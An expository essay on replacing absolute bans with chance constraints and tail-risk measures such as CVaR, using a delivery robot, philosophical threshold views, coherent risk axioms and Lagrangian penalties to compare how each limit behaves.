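# Limiting the probability and severity of forbidden acts: chance constraints and tail-risk measures in place of absolute bans

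## Why not simply forbid the act?

A chance constraint limits the probability that an agent does something it must not do. A limit on conditional value-at-risk caps the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Engineers in control and robotics use both kinds of limit for machines that act under uncertainty. Moral philosophers debate the threshold view, which resembles a chance constraint and holds that a prohibition applies once the probability of breaching it passes a set level. All of these replace the absolute ban, a simpler rule that no benefit can override.

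Absolute bans have advantages. The AI company Anthropic sets "hard constraints" on some high-stakes behaviours that its Claude models should never engage in, because bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. It adds that such rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Barrington (2023) makes a more general case in *Absolutist AI*. If an AI system sets out to kill millions of people, its goals are far more likely to have gone wrong than to reflect what its designers want, so a prohibition should improve its behaviour. A ban would also help a system that learns by trial and error, since some errors are too harmful to make even once. The argument is good if the agent knows which acts the ban covers, but usually the agent has only probabilities.

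### A robot, its choices and its ban

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a town and must not hit a person. With invented figures, taking one parcel along the high street is quick and has a one in a million chance of hitting someone. Taking the back lanes is slower, with a chance of one in ten million. The robot can also stay in the depot, where the chance is one in a billion because a brake might fail on the sloping floor as somebody walks past.

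Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of how to choose in such a case. It attaches a number, the utility, to each possible outcome, and a higher number means a stronger reason to bring that outcome about. The expected utility of an option A is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O), summed over the possible outcomes O.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a doctor choosing among three drugs. Drug A will relieve the patient's skin complaint but not cure it (utility 90). Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely (100) and the other will kill the patient (−100), but the doctor cannot tell which is which. B and C each have an expected utility of 0 and A has 90, so the doctor should prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug. For the robot, let a prompt delivery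 be worth 10, a late one 8 and no delivery 0.

A trip consists of many decisions, which the agent makes by following a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in every situation, or state, it may meet. A run, or trajectory, is the resulting sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. One policy can produce many runs because the world is partly random. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on safety filters for learning agents, defines a set of safe states and counts a run as safe for h steps if it stays inside that set throughout. A ban instead defines a set of forbidden runs. For the robot, these are all the runs in which it hits somebody, and a violation is the event that the actual run is one of them.

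### The infinite penalty

A designer might build the ban into an agent that maximises expected utility by giving every forbidden outcome a utility of minus infinity. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) represent absolute duties this way in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*. According to Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, their model assigns a utility of −∞ to the result of an absolutely prohibited act and +∞ to that of an absolutely obligatory one, while acts that involve no absolute duty keep finite values. Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that a finite penalty, however large, would not work if each small benefit adds the same amount as the last, because enough of these benefits would together outweigh it.

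The encoding works when outcomes are certain, but it fails with the robot's probabilities. The high street has an expected utility of 0.999999 × 10 + 0.000001 × (−∞), which is −∞, because an infinite quantity stays infinite when multiplied by any positive probability. The back lanes, the depot and driving straight at a pedestrian also have an expected utility of −∞. An agent that picks any option with the highest expected utility may therefore pick any of the four, including driving at the pedestrian.

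Smith gives a medical example. A patient will die without treatment, and any of three medicines would cure the disease, but their probabilities of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Any sensible doctor would choose the third. If death carries an infinite penalty, however, all three have the same expected value, so the doctor has no basis for choosing between them.

The problem gets worse if the robot also has an absolute positive duty, such as giving way to ambulances, worth +∞ when it complies. Every option then has some chance of fulfilling one duty and some chance of violating the other, so the sum contains both +∞ and −∞ and is undefined. Tarsney calls the general condition "Pascalian paralysis", after Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake, however improbable, outweighs every finite consideration.

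One repair keeps the priority but drops the infinity. Each outcome gets two numbers, the first for violations and the second for everything else, and the agent considers the second only to break a tie in the first. Smith shows that this distinguishes between the medicines, which score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 on the first number, so the third wins. But the robot's options score −0.000001, −0.0000001 and −0.000000001, so the depot wins every day. Exact ties between probabilities are rare, so the value of a delivery hardly ever affects the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the approach "implausibly fanatical" because it requires an agent to minimise the probability of a violation no matter what else is lost.

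### Striking out the risky options

A designer can instead leave the utilities alone and remove every option that has any chance of a violation. The usual device is a shield, a filter between the agent and the world that blocks unsafe actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes the classical kind for agents in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in which each action leads to the next state with given probabilities. A classical shield blocks any action that leads, immediately or later, to a bad state with any positive probability. This works very well where zero risk is achievable, as it might be for a robot in a locked, empty warehouse, and the shield never interferes with an agent that already complies.

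In a town, a shield that forbids any action with a chance of collision rules out the high street, the lanes and the depot, leaving the robot with no permitted action. Stopping is also an action, and cutting the motors halfway over a crossing can still cause a collision. Designers need a fallback even when they allow some risk, because every available action may exceed the limit. In that case, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows the actions whose probability of a safe run is within a small margin of the best available.

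Engineers do often set probabilities to zero. If a model of the depot leaves out brake failure, the depot counts as perfectly safe. But leaving it out means somebody has decided that brake failure is too improbable to matter, which applies a threshold even if the modeller doesn't know its level. The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, whose work Smith builds on, proposes stating the threshold openly and leaving out of the model any outcome whose probability lies below it.

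### Huemer's three answers

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, states the difficulty without relying on any particular encoding. Suppose that a certain kind of act is wrong whatever its benefits, and that an agent is considering an action that has probability p of being of that kind. Huemer sees three possible views of this case.

Under zero risk tolerance, the ban applies to every action that has any chance of being the forbidden kind. Almost any action has some chance of fitting almost any description. Whatever a person does this afternoon might break a forgotten promise made years ago, so someone who holds promises to be absolutely binding would have to conclude that every action is wrong.

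On the second, the ban applies only when p equals 1. Below that, whether the act is allowed depends on its consequences. Since almost nothing is certain, the ban would almost never apply. The robot would be allowed to drive into a crowd with a 99.9 per cent chance of hitting somebody if delivering the parcel mattered enough.

The third view sets a threshold t between 0 and 1. If the risk is above t, the ban holds regardless of the benefits, but good enough consequences can justify a lower risk.

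Huemer illustrates the choice with criminal trials. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If a court must be absolutely certain of guilt, it can never punish anyone. If it can convict with less certainty, the courts will almost certainly punish some innocent people over the years, and whoever sets up the system knows this in advance. The example is also an objection to the threshold, because a standard of proof that looks strict in a single trial makes wrongful convictions almost certain across all of a country's trials.

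Huemer raises two objections to limiting the ban to what an agent intends. Under that limit, a pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but he can know that he is not aiming at their deaths, so a tolerance of zero would leave him free to act. Huemer's first objection is that people may have intentions they are unaware of, so they cannot be certain about their intentions either. Confining the ban to conscious intentions might solve that. The second objection is harder to answer. Someone may deliberately harm a person who has a probability p of being innocent, and we must then decide again which values of p are acceptable. Limiting the ban to intentions would also not help with the delivery robot, because people on the pavement want it not to hit them, whether or not the collision was intended.

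A ban that applies at any nonzero probability forbids nearly every action, and one that applies only at certainty forbids almost none. The natural fallback is a threshold in between, which can separate an ordinary drive from a reckless one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which is plainly permissible even though the driver might kill a pedestrian. It offers, as an illustration, the rule that an action is permissible only if its probability of killing an innocent person is below 0.1 per cent. Tarsney reports that threshold views have become a major focus of the recent literature. Huemer rejects them because two actions that are each below the threshold can together exceed it.

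### A finite penalty

Huemer prefers to give up the infinite weight. If a certain violation counts against an action with a finite weight W, then a probability p of a violation counts against it with weight p × W. The ban is then no longer absolute, because the agent will accept the risk whenever the action is otherwise worth more than p × W, and will accept even a certain violation if the action is otherwise worth more than W.

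In the robot's case, a penalty of 1 million sends it down the high street, 10 million sends it through the lanes, and 100 million keeps it in the depot. The size of a penalty doesn't show whether it amounts to a ban, so a designer who picks one by feel may be badly surprised. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published reward functions, the scores that a self-driving system learns to maximise, and calculated how many kilometres per collision would make driving score the same as standing still. Even the most risk-averse function would have scored driving above standing still for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. A low penalty can be defended on the grounds that a system penalised too heavily at first would never drive and so never learn, but according to the paper, the penalty would then generally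 have to rise as the driving improves.

A finite penalty can keep part of the ban if the benefits are capped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the value of saving lives never exceeds 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Saving lives then never justifies killing an innocent person for certain, but saving enough of them justifies a risk of up to 10 per cent, which few people who believe in the ban would accept.

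### What a threshold leaves open

A threshold on probability alone ignores severity, so it treats a collision with one person the same as a collision with a bus queue. Barrington similarly objects to rounding small probabilities down to zero, because an agent that did so would not care whether a small risk threatened one life or a billion. He would instead round the expected weight of the violation, which grows with severity, so that a small risk to one life can be rounded to zero without also ignoring the same risk to a billion. Averaging over the worst cases also takes severity into account.

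A probability limit also has to be set at some level, and the figures in the philosophical literature are mostly illustrations that vary enormously. Smith uses two in a hundred million as an example of a risk small enough to ignore. Tarsney derives a threshold of 0.5 for the simplest cases, 25 million times higher, and concedes that it seems far too lax for a judge who may be sentencing an innocent person. He also asks why a 0.27 chance of breaking a promise should be entirely acceptable and a 0.28 chance strictly forbidden.

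A risk level such as "one in a million" means little without a unit, which might be each steering decision, each trip or each year. If the robot makes 10,000 trips a year at one in a million per trip, its chance of hitting somebody during the year is about 1 per cent.

The last open question is how many agents share the limit. If 10,000 such robots make 100 million trips a year, each taking the full permitted risk on every trip, the fleet hits about 100 people a year even though each robot stays within its limit.

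## What exactly do the two kinds of limit forbid?

A chance constraint sorts policies before anyone knows how a run will turn out. A policy passes if

P(violation) ≤ δ,

where δ, the tolerance, is the largest probability of violation that the limit allows over a stated unit, such as one trip or one year. A robot whose policy passes may still hit somebody, and one whose policy fails may never touch anyone. Give the delivery robot a tolerance of one in two million per trip, and the high street, at one in a million, is out. The back lanes and the depot both pass. The robot then chooses between them on their other merits and takes the lanes, because a late delivery is worth more than none.

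The operations researchers Charnes and Cooper published *Chance-Constrained Programming* in 1959. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, also credit Symonds, Miller, Wagner and Prékopa with introducing such problems. They describe the constraint as a compromise with the stricter demand that a requirement hold whatever happens. The usual form is

minimise f(x) subject to P(F(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

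Here x is the decision, f(x) is the quantity to be minimised and ξ stands for everything random. F is the amount by which the outcome exceeds a limit, so a positive F is a violation and a negative F means the outcome is within the limit. If the robot must stay at least half a metre away from people, F is 0.5 minus its smallest distance in metres from anyone during the trip.

F can also be a list of requirements, in which case a joint chance constraint limits the probability that the agent breaks any of them. Suppose the robot has a 1 per cent chance of coming too close to a pedestrian and a 1 per cent chance of coming too close to a cyclist, so it meets a separate 1 per cent limit for each. The chance of at least one incident is 1 per cent if both always happen on the same trips, and rises to 2 per cent if they never do. A joint limit of 1 per cent would allow this policy only in the first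 case. The requirements can also apply at different moments, so that a joint limit covers a whole trip, while a per-step limit (ε) applies to each steering decision separately. Any joint constraint can be written as a single one by making F the largest of the separate excesses, though Nemirovski and Shapiro warn that this can destroy a simple structure that made the separate requirements easy to handle.

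### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) comes from finance. Let Z be the loss on a run, with larger numbers worse, and let α be a small fraction such as 5 per cent. Then

VaR(Z; α) = the smallest z for which P(Z > z) ≤ α.

If a bank's daily value at risk (VaR) at 5 per cent is £1 million, it has at most a one in twenty chance of losing more than that in a day. A limit on VaR is a chance constraint expressed in units of loss, since VaR(F; δ) ≤ 0 holds exactly when P(F > 0) ≤ δ. Like a chance constraint, VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond the cut-off, although its name suggests a measure of severity. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone compare an option that costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with one that costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At a tail fraction of 0.3, VaR is 2 for the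 first option and 1.99 for the second, so an agent that minimises VaR picks the second, despite its one in five chance of costing ten billion.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that it equals

CVaR(Z; α) = the minimum over t of { t + (1/α) × E[max(Z − t, 0)] }.

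In this formula t is a trial cut-off, and max(Z − t, 0) is the overshoot, the amount by which the loss exceeds the cut-off, or zero if it doesn't. E is the average over all cases, and dividing by α spreads the overshoot over the worst fraction only. If t rises by a small amount, the first term grows by that amount and the second shrinks by that amount times P(Z > t)/α. Raising t therefore lowers the total as long as more than a fraction α of cases lie above t, so the total reaches its minimum when t reaches VaR. Nobody needs to know VaR beforehand, because the minimisation finds it.

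The meaning of β varies between papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev use it for the share of cases below the cut-off, so their CVaR at 0.95 averages the worst 5 per cent. Akella, Dixit and colleagues use it for the worst share in *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024). When the worst share is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average loss, and as that share shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible loss.

Suppose now that the robot has a slow and a fast setting, each with a 1 per cent chance of a collision. A slow collision leaves a bruise, a loss of 1, and a fast one puts somebody in hospital, a loss of 100. No limit on the probability of a collision can tell the settings apart, and VaR at 5 per cent is 0 for both. The worst 5 per cent of trips consists of 1 per cent with a collision and 4 per cent without, so CVaR is

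slow: (0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 0.2

fast: (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 20.

A cap of 1 on CVaR would permit the slow setting and forbid the fast one.

At the slow setting, the robot's CVaR is 0.2 because it averages the losses over all the collisions and just enough harmless trips to make up 5 per cent. Textbooks often describe CVaR as the mean of the losses at or above VaR, which is correct for the continuously distributed losses that Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed but not for the robot's. Its VaR is 0 and every trip has a loss of at least 0, so that mean covers all trips and is only 0.01. The mean of the losses strictly above VaR is 1, which is also different from CVaR. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes counting only some of the harmless trips as splitting "the atom" of probability at the VaR value, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*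 develops the theory for losses whose distribution has jumps.

### When every violation is equally bad

Many bans have no degrees. Let the loss be 1 if a violation occurs, with probability p, and 0 otherwise. If p is at most α, the worst fraction α includes every violation, and

CVaR = p/α.

If p is larger than α, CVaR is 1. Capping CVaR at some c below 1 is therefore the same as the chance constraint p ≤ cα. For instance, capping CVaR at 0.2 over the worst 5 per cent of cases means tolerating a 1 per cent probability of violation. CVaR adds something to a chance constraint only where violations differ in severity. Majumdar and Pavone accordingly consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not where a range of losses matters. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) gives examples in which the size of the harm matters because some harm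 is unavoidable. A city's drains will sometimes overflow, so the engineer also wants to limit how much water escapes.

If the total probability of any loss is at most α, CVaR is the average loss divided by α. The slow and fast settings have average losses of 0.01 and 1, so their CVaRs at 5 per cent are twenty times those figures. CVaR at 5 per cent therefore gives a one in a million chance of a loss of 100 the same score as a one in ten thousand chance of a loss of 1. To make the limit stricter on the rare catastrophe, a designer has to choose a tail fraction smaller than the probability of a violation. Limits can also be combined. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) proposes using CVaR limits at different levels to shape the whole distribution of a portfolio's profits and losses.

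### Limiting the average cost

A simpler expected-cost constraint requires E[Z] ≤ μ, where μ is the highest average violation cost the designer will accept. It doesn't separately limit rare, large violations. If every violation costs 1, the average cost equals p, the probability of a violation, so the constraint is also a chance constraint. When violations have different costs, it can be much weaker.

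*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves this in two lines. The paper is about fine-tuning, the further training of a language model for a new task, which can damage its handling of harmful requests. The average damage over a set of safety examples can stay within a limit μ even when the damage on a few of them is severe. Let τ be a level of damage that counts as unacceptable, larger than μ, and let q be any frequency for which q × τ is less than μ. Suppose the damage is slightly more than τ with probability q and zero otherwise. If the excess over τ is small enough, the average stays within μ, yet unacceptable damage occurs with probability q.

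For example, let the permitted average μ be 1 and let τ be 10. If damage is 11 in 9 per cent of cases and zero in the rest, it averages 0.99, which is within the limit on the average even though the damage in those 9 per cent of cases is more than ten times that limit.

A low enough limit on the average does, however, imply a chance constraint. If a fraction q of cases exceed τ, they alone add more than q × τ to the average, so q must be less than μ/τ (Markov's inequality). To ensure that damage exceeds 10 in no more than 1 per cent of cases, a designer could require an average of at most 0.1. But that would also forbid a model with damage of 0.2 on every example, which is far below 10. Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit the share of safety examples on which the damage exceeds τ, which is a chance constraint over the examples.

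### A stricter substitute for the chance constraint

Engineers also apply CVaR to F, the amount by which an outcome exceeds a limit, and require

CVaR(F; δ) ≤ 0.

Any policy that meets this requirement also meets the chance constraint. If more than a fraction δ of runs ended in a violation, F would be positive throughout the worst fraction δ, so its average there would exceed the maximum of zero. The reverse doesn't hold, because a policy that exceeds the limit by a metre in exactly 1 per cent of runs satisfies a 1 per cent chance constraint but fails the CVaR version.

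How much stricter the CVaR constraint is depends on the distribution. Under Rockafellar and Uryasev's formulas for a normal distribution, a 5 per cent chance constraint requires the average outcome to be at least 1.64 standard deviations inside the limit, and a CVaR constraint at the same level requires at least 2.06. At the larger margin, the probability of a violation is about 2 per cent.

Engineers accept the extra caution because problems with chance constraints are often very hard to solve. One reason is that the set of permitted decisions may not be convex. In a convex set, any blend of two permitted decisions is also permitted, and if the quantity being minimised is convex too, a search that finds no improvement nearby has found the best decision overall. Suppose a robot is choosing its line along a path. On 1 per cent of trips somebody steps out on the right, and only the extreme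 left edge is safe. On another 1 per cent somebody steps out on the left, and only the extreme right edge is safe. On all other trips every line is safe. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the robot may use either edge but nothing in between, because those lines are unsafe on 2 per cent of trips. A search that starts at one edge and moves in small steps will never find the other.

Nemirovski and Shapiro explain why CVaR avoids such gaps. The probability of a violation is the average of a step function, which is 1 when F is positive and 0 otherwise. They replace the step with a curve that never lies below it, so that the curve's average is an upper bound on the probability. The curve must be convex and must never decrease, which makes the resulting limit convex in the decision x whenever F is. Up to a choice of scale, the lowest such curve is the bent line max(1 + F/t, 0), for some positive t.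 Requiring its average to be at most δ gives

(1/t) × E[max(F + t, 0)] ≤ δ.

Multiplying by t/δ and moving t to the left gives

−t + (1/δ) × E[max(F + t, 0)] ≤ 0,

which is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression with the cut-off at −t. So CVaR is the least strict limit that this method can produce.

A CVaR limit can still be too strict. On the one-metre path, the worst 1 per cent of trips exceeds the limit by at least half a metre on average, whichever line the robot takes. The CVaR limit therefore forbids every line, including the two edges that the chance constraint allowed.

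### Adding risks together

Adding up separate VaRs can also understate the VaR of the combined loss. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100. At a tail fraction of 5 per cent, each has a VaR of 0. The chance that at least one causes a loss is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent, which is above 5 per cent, so the VaR of their combined loss is 100.

CVaR is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80 for each robot. For the pair, the worst 5 per cent consists of the 0.16 per cent of cases in which both cause a loss and 4.84 per cent in which one does, so CVaR is

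(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2.

This is less than 160, the sum of the separate figures. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, made that property one of four that a measure of risk ought to have, and called measures with all four coherent. For a risk measure ρ they are:

- Monotonicity: if Z is at most Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost c adds c to the risk, so ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c.
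- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by b ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by b, so ρ(bZ) = bρ(Z).
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

CVaR has all four properties, but VaR lacks subadditivity. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

Majumdar and Pavone argue that risk measures for robots should satisfy the same axioms. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes every owner pay a deposit, ρ(Z), large enough to cover the harm a robot may do. Monotonicity means that if the harm from one car would cost less than the harm from another in both sun and rain, the first car should not need a larger deposit. Positive homogeneity means that changing the currency rescales the deposit by the same factor as the costs. Subadditivity means that two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate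 deposits, since one may do well when the other fails.

Adding the variance to the average cost is common in robotics, but this measure breaks monotonicity, the most obvious of these rules. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs, with one that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, yet it gets the higher risk score, 3.75 against 3.44, because its costs are more spread out.

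Every coherent measure can also be interpreted as a guard against errors in the probabilities, because it equals the highest average loss over some set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. When α is 5 per cent, the maximum factor is 20, so the fast robot's 1 per cent chance of a loss of 100 becomes a 20 per cent chance at worst. That gives an average loss of 20, the same CVaR as before.

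The case for the axioms is weaker where the deposit interpretation fits badly. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity makes sense for a humanoid robot that incurs one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target. The robot can't do the two tasks separately, so the purpose of separate deposits is unclear. Majumdar and Pavone also assume that all costs are in money, which is hard to accept when the loss is a death. And the axioms apply to a single assessment, so a measure that satisfies them all can still give conflicting assessments at different points in a run.

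Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, raise an objection from insurance. They think that no set of axioms is best and that the word "coherent" misleadingly suggests that all other measures are inadequate. In their example, two portfolios each have a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two losses are identical whenever they exceed 0.9. If a regulator sets reserves by the CVaR of the worst 15 per cent, the portfolios need 0.925 each, or 1.85 in total, but only 1.8 after a merger. The average loss that the reserves fail to cover rises from about 0.006 to 0.01. The merged company holds less in reserve because its risks are supposed to offset each other, but the largest losses occur together. Dhaene and colleagues also cite an argument by Föllmer and Schied that risk can grow faster than size, since a very large holding is hard to sell.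 If that is right, homogeneity and subadditivity both fail. The harm from injuries might also grow faster than their number, if a hospital that copes with five casualties is overwhelmed by fifty.

The merger example is a good reason not to size a reserve by CVaR alone, but the subadditivity inequality still holds for the two portfolios. With a CVaR cap of 80, each of the two robots passes, but the pair, at 103.2, would fail the same cap. Subadditivity guarantees only that the pair's CVaR is at most 160, the sum of the two caps.

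### Losses without a finite average

CVaR is an average, and some distributions have such heavy tails that the average is infinite. Suppose a policy's chance of causing a loss larger than z is 1/z, for every z from 1 upwards. VaR at 5 per cent is 20. The average loss beyond that point is infinite, because losses ten times as large are a tenth as likely, so each tenfold range of losses adds as much to the average as the one before. CVaR is infinite at every tail fraction, so any cap on it forbids the policy. If all the available policies have tails like this, CVaR can't rank them, just as an infinite penalty could not rank Smith's three medicines.

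Real losses are bounded, if only by the number of people who could be harmed, but CVaR then depends largely on the bound. If losses in this example stop at 1,000, CVaR at 5 per cent is about 98, and if they stop at a million it is about 236. VaR is 20 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how far losses go beyond that point. A chance constraint avoids the infinity for the same reason, but a strict one still requires knowledge of the tail. *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford University, calls a confidence level of 0.999 "meaningless" for anyone who isn't sure of the distribution's tails.

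## Does an agent under such a limit still maximise expected utility?

A chance constraint or a cap on CVaR rules out some policies, and the agent then usually chooses the remaining policy with the highest expected utility. Within a single problem, it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function subtracts a finite penalty for each violation. But the size of that penalty differs between problems. It can also change when the agent learns something, which sometimes gives the agent a reason not to learn.

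### The penalty hidden in the limit

Let U be the utility of everything except the violation itself. The agent's problem is to

maximise E[U] subject to P(violation) ≤ δ.

Lagrange's method for constrained problems moves the limit into the quantity to be maximised, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

maximise E[U] − λ × (P(violation) − δ).

Now let V be 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise. The probability of a violation is the average of V, so the expression equals

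E[U − λV] + λδ.

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent therefore maximises the expected value of U − λV, an ordinary utility function in which each violation subtracts λ.

Suppose a policy has the highest score for some λ and uses exactly the tolerance δ. Any other policy within the limit has a penalty no larger than this one's, so if it also had a higher E[U], it would have a higher score, contradicting the assumption. The first policy therefore has the highest E[U] within the limit. Conversely, if the agent may randomise and at least one policy is strictly inside the limit, the best permitted policy has the highest score for some λ.

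Suppose an agent may accept at most a 5 per cent chance of a violation, and must choose between a safe option worth 0 and a risky option that gains 10 but has a 10 per cent chance of a violation. With a penalty of λ for a violation, the risky option scores 10 − 0.1λ, which equals the safe option's 0 when λ is 100. If the risky option gains 1,000 instead, the two are equal when λ is 10,000.

No single penalty can replace the limit in both cases. At 100, the agent takes the risky option for a gain of 1,000, because the expected penalty is 10. At 10,000, it refuses even a tenth of the permitted risk for a gain of 10. A fixed tolerance therefore doesn't imply a fixed judgement of how bad a violation is. The implied penalty for the same violation is a hundred times larger in the second problem, only because the agent has more to gain. A tax on pollution and a cap on pollution differ in a similar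 way, since a tax fixes the price and lets the quantity vary, while a cap does the opposite.

Someone who wants a ban may see it as an advantage that the implied penalty on risk rises with the possible gain, because this stops a large enough gain from justifying a 10 per cent risk. The weakness is that the penalty falls to zero when the agent's preferred option is already within the limit.

### Using the whole tolerance

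A limit gives an agent no reason to stay well inside it. If one permitted option gains 10 with a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation and another gains 10.01 with a 4.9 per cent chance, the agent takes the second. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes the related complaint that theories which ignore improbable outcomes leave an agent indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

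A chance constraint does avoid another of his objections. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray and hitting civilians. Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's would hit either a building with 99 people or one with 101, each with a probability of 0.2 per cent. If both commanders ignore every outcome less probable than 0.3 per cent, Doris may fire but Boris may not. A chance constraint adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which civilians die, so a limit of 0.3 per cent rules out both tests.

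Barrington proposes a rule called Filtered Maximization, which has the same two steps that a constrained agent follows. An agent using the rule assigns each outcome a "duty value", removes the acts whose expected duty value is too low, and picks the remaining act with the highest expected value. If all violations have the same duty value and all other outcomes have a duty value of zero, the filter is a chance constraint.

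Randomising lets the agent use tolerance that would otherwise go unused. If the risky option offers a gain of 10, tossing a coin between it and the safe option gives a 5 per cent chance of a violation and an expected gain of 5, which meets the limit and beats the safe option. For the delivery robot, with its tolerance of one in two million per trip, the best policy is to choose at random, taking the high street with probability 4/9 and the back lanes with probability 5/9.

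Randomising also shows that λ is the rate at which the expected gain rises with the tolerance. If the tolerance rises from 5 to 6 per cent, the agent can take the risky option 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. That adds 1 to the expected gain when the risky option is worth 10, and 100 when it is worth 1,000. Dividing by the extra 0.01 of tolerance again gives a λ of 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

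All decisions under one limit share the same λ. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face the small gain or the large one, and the 5 per cent limit applies to both cases together. It does best by always refusing the small gain and always taking the large one, for an expected gain of 500. If it had to meet the limit in each case separately, it would toss a coin each time to decide whether to take the gain, and its expected gain would be 252.5.

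Whether a coin toss complies with the limit depends on when somebody checks. Before the toss, the chance of a violation is 5 per cent. If the coin selects the risky option, the chance rises to 10 per cent, which is over the limit. A designer can prevent the agent from taking that option by applying the limit to each action just before the agent takes it. The agent in the example then has to choose the safe option.

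### Which axioms fail

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms. The constrained agent breaks two of them, independence and continuity.

Independence requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third option C to the same gamble between B and C. Suppose A yields 10 with a 4 per cent chance of a violation, B yields 8 with no chance of one, and C has a 10 per cent chance of one. If the limit is 5 per cent, the agent prefers A to B. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets C instead. The gamble with A has a 7 per cent chance of a violation, which exceeds the limit, while the gamble with B has a 5 per cent chance, which is allowed, so the agent now prefers the gamble with B. The preference reverses because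 the limit applies to the overall chance of a violation, so the risk the agent may take if the coin lands heads depends on the risk it would have faced if the coin had landed tails.

Continuity requires that a small enough chance of something worse should not make an agent reject a better option. Suppose the limit on the chance of a violation is 5 per cent. Option A gains 10 with exactly a 5 per cent chance of a violation, B is safe and worth 0, and C is over the limit. The agent prefers A to B. But if choosing A carries even a one in a billion chance of getting C instead, the total risk exceeds 5 per cent and the agent must choose B. This problem arises only when an option is exactly at the limit, but an agent that uses its whole tolerance is usually choosing such options.

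The limit also doesn't rank forbidden options against each other. A shield therefore needs its fallback rule, because if no option complies, an agent that compared only gains would pick the most profitable violation.

A defender of the limit can reply that the axioms concern preferences and the limit isn't a preference. A shopper with £50 maximises her utility over the baskets she can afford, and her budget doesn't make her irrational. The comparison works for an agent that makes one choice with fixed beliefs. But a chance constraint permits or forbids an act according to the agent's current probabilities, whereas what the shopper can afford doesn't depend on what she knows about the goods.

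### When it pays not to know

Suppose an act gains 10 and has a 4 per cent chance of being a violation, while doing nothing gains 0. If the limit allows a 5 per cent chance of violation, the agent may act and expects to gain 10. Then somebody offers to tell it, for free, whether the act would be a violation. In 96 per cent of cases it learns that the act would not be one, and it gains 10. In the other 4 per cent it learns that a violation is certain. If the limit applies again to the new probability, it cannot act and gains nothing. Its expected gain with the information is 9.6, so it would give up as much as 0.4 to avoid being told.

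The information would have cut the chance of a violation from 4 per cent to zero. None of that benefit counts in the agent's favour, because its utility contains no cost for violations and it was already within the limit. In terms of the multiplier, λ is zero before the news, since more tolerance would be useless. After bad news, it takes a penalty of at least 10 to hold the agent back. (An agent that may randomise after the bad news would go ahead one time in twenty, knowing that the act was a violation, and its expected gain would be 9.62.)

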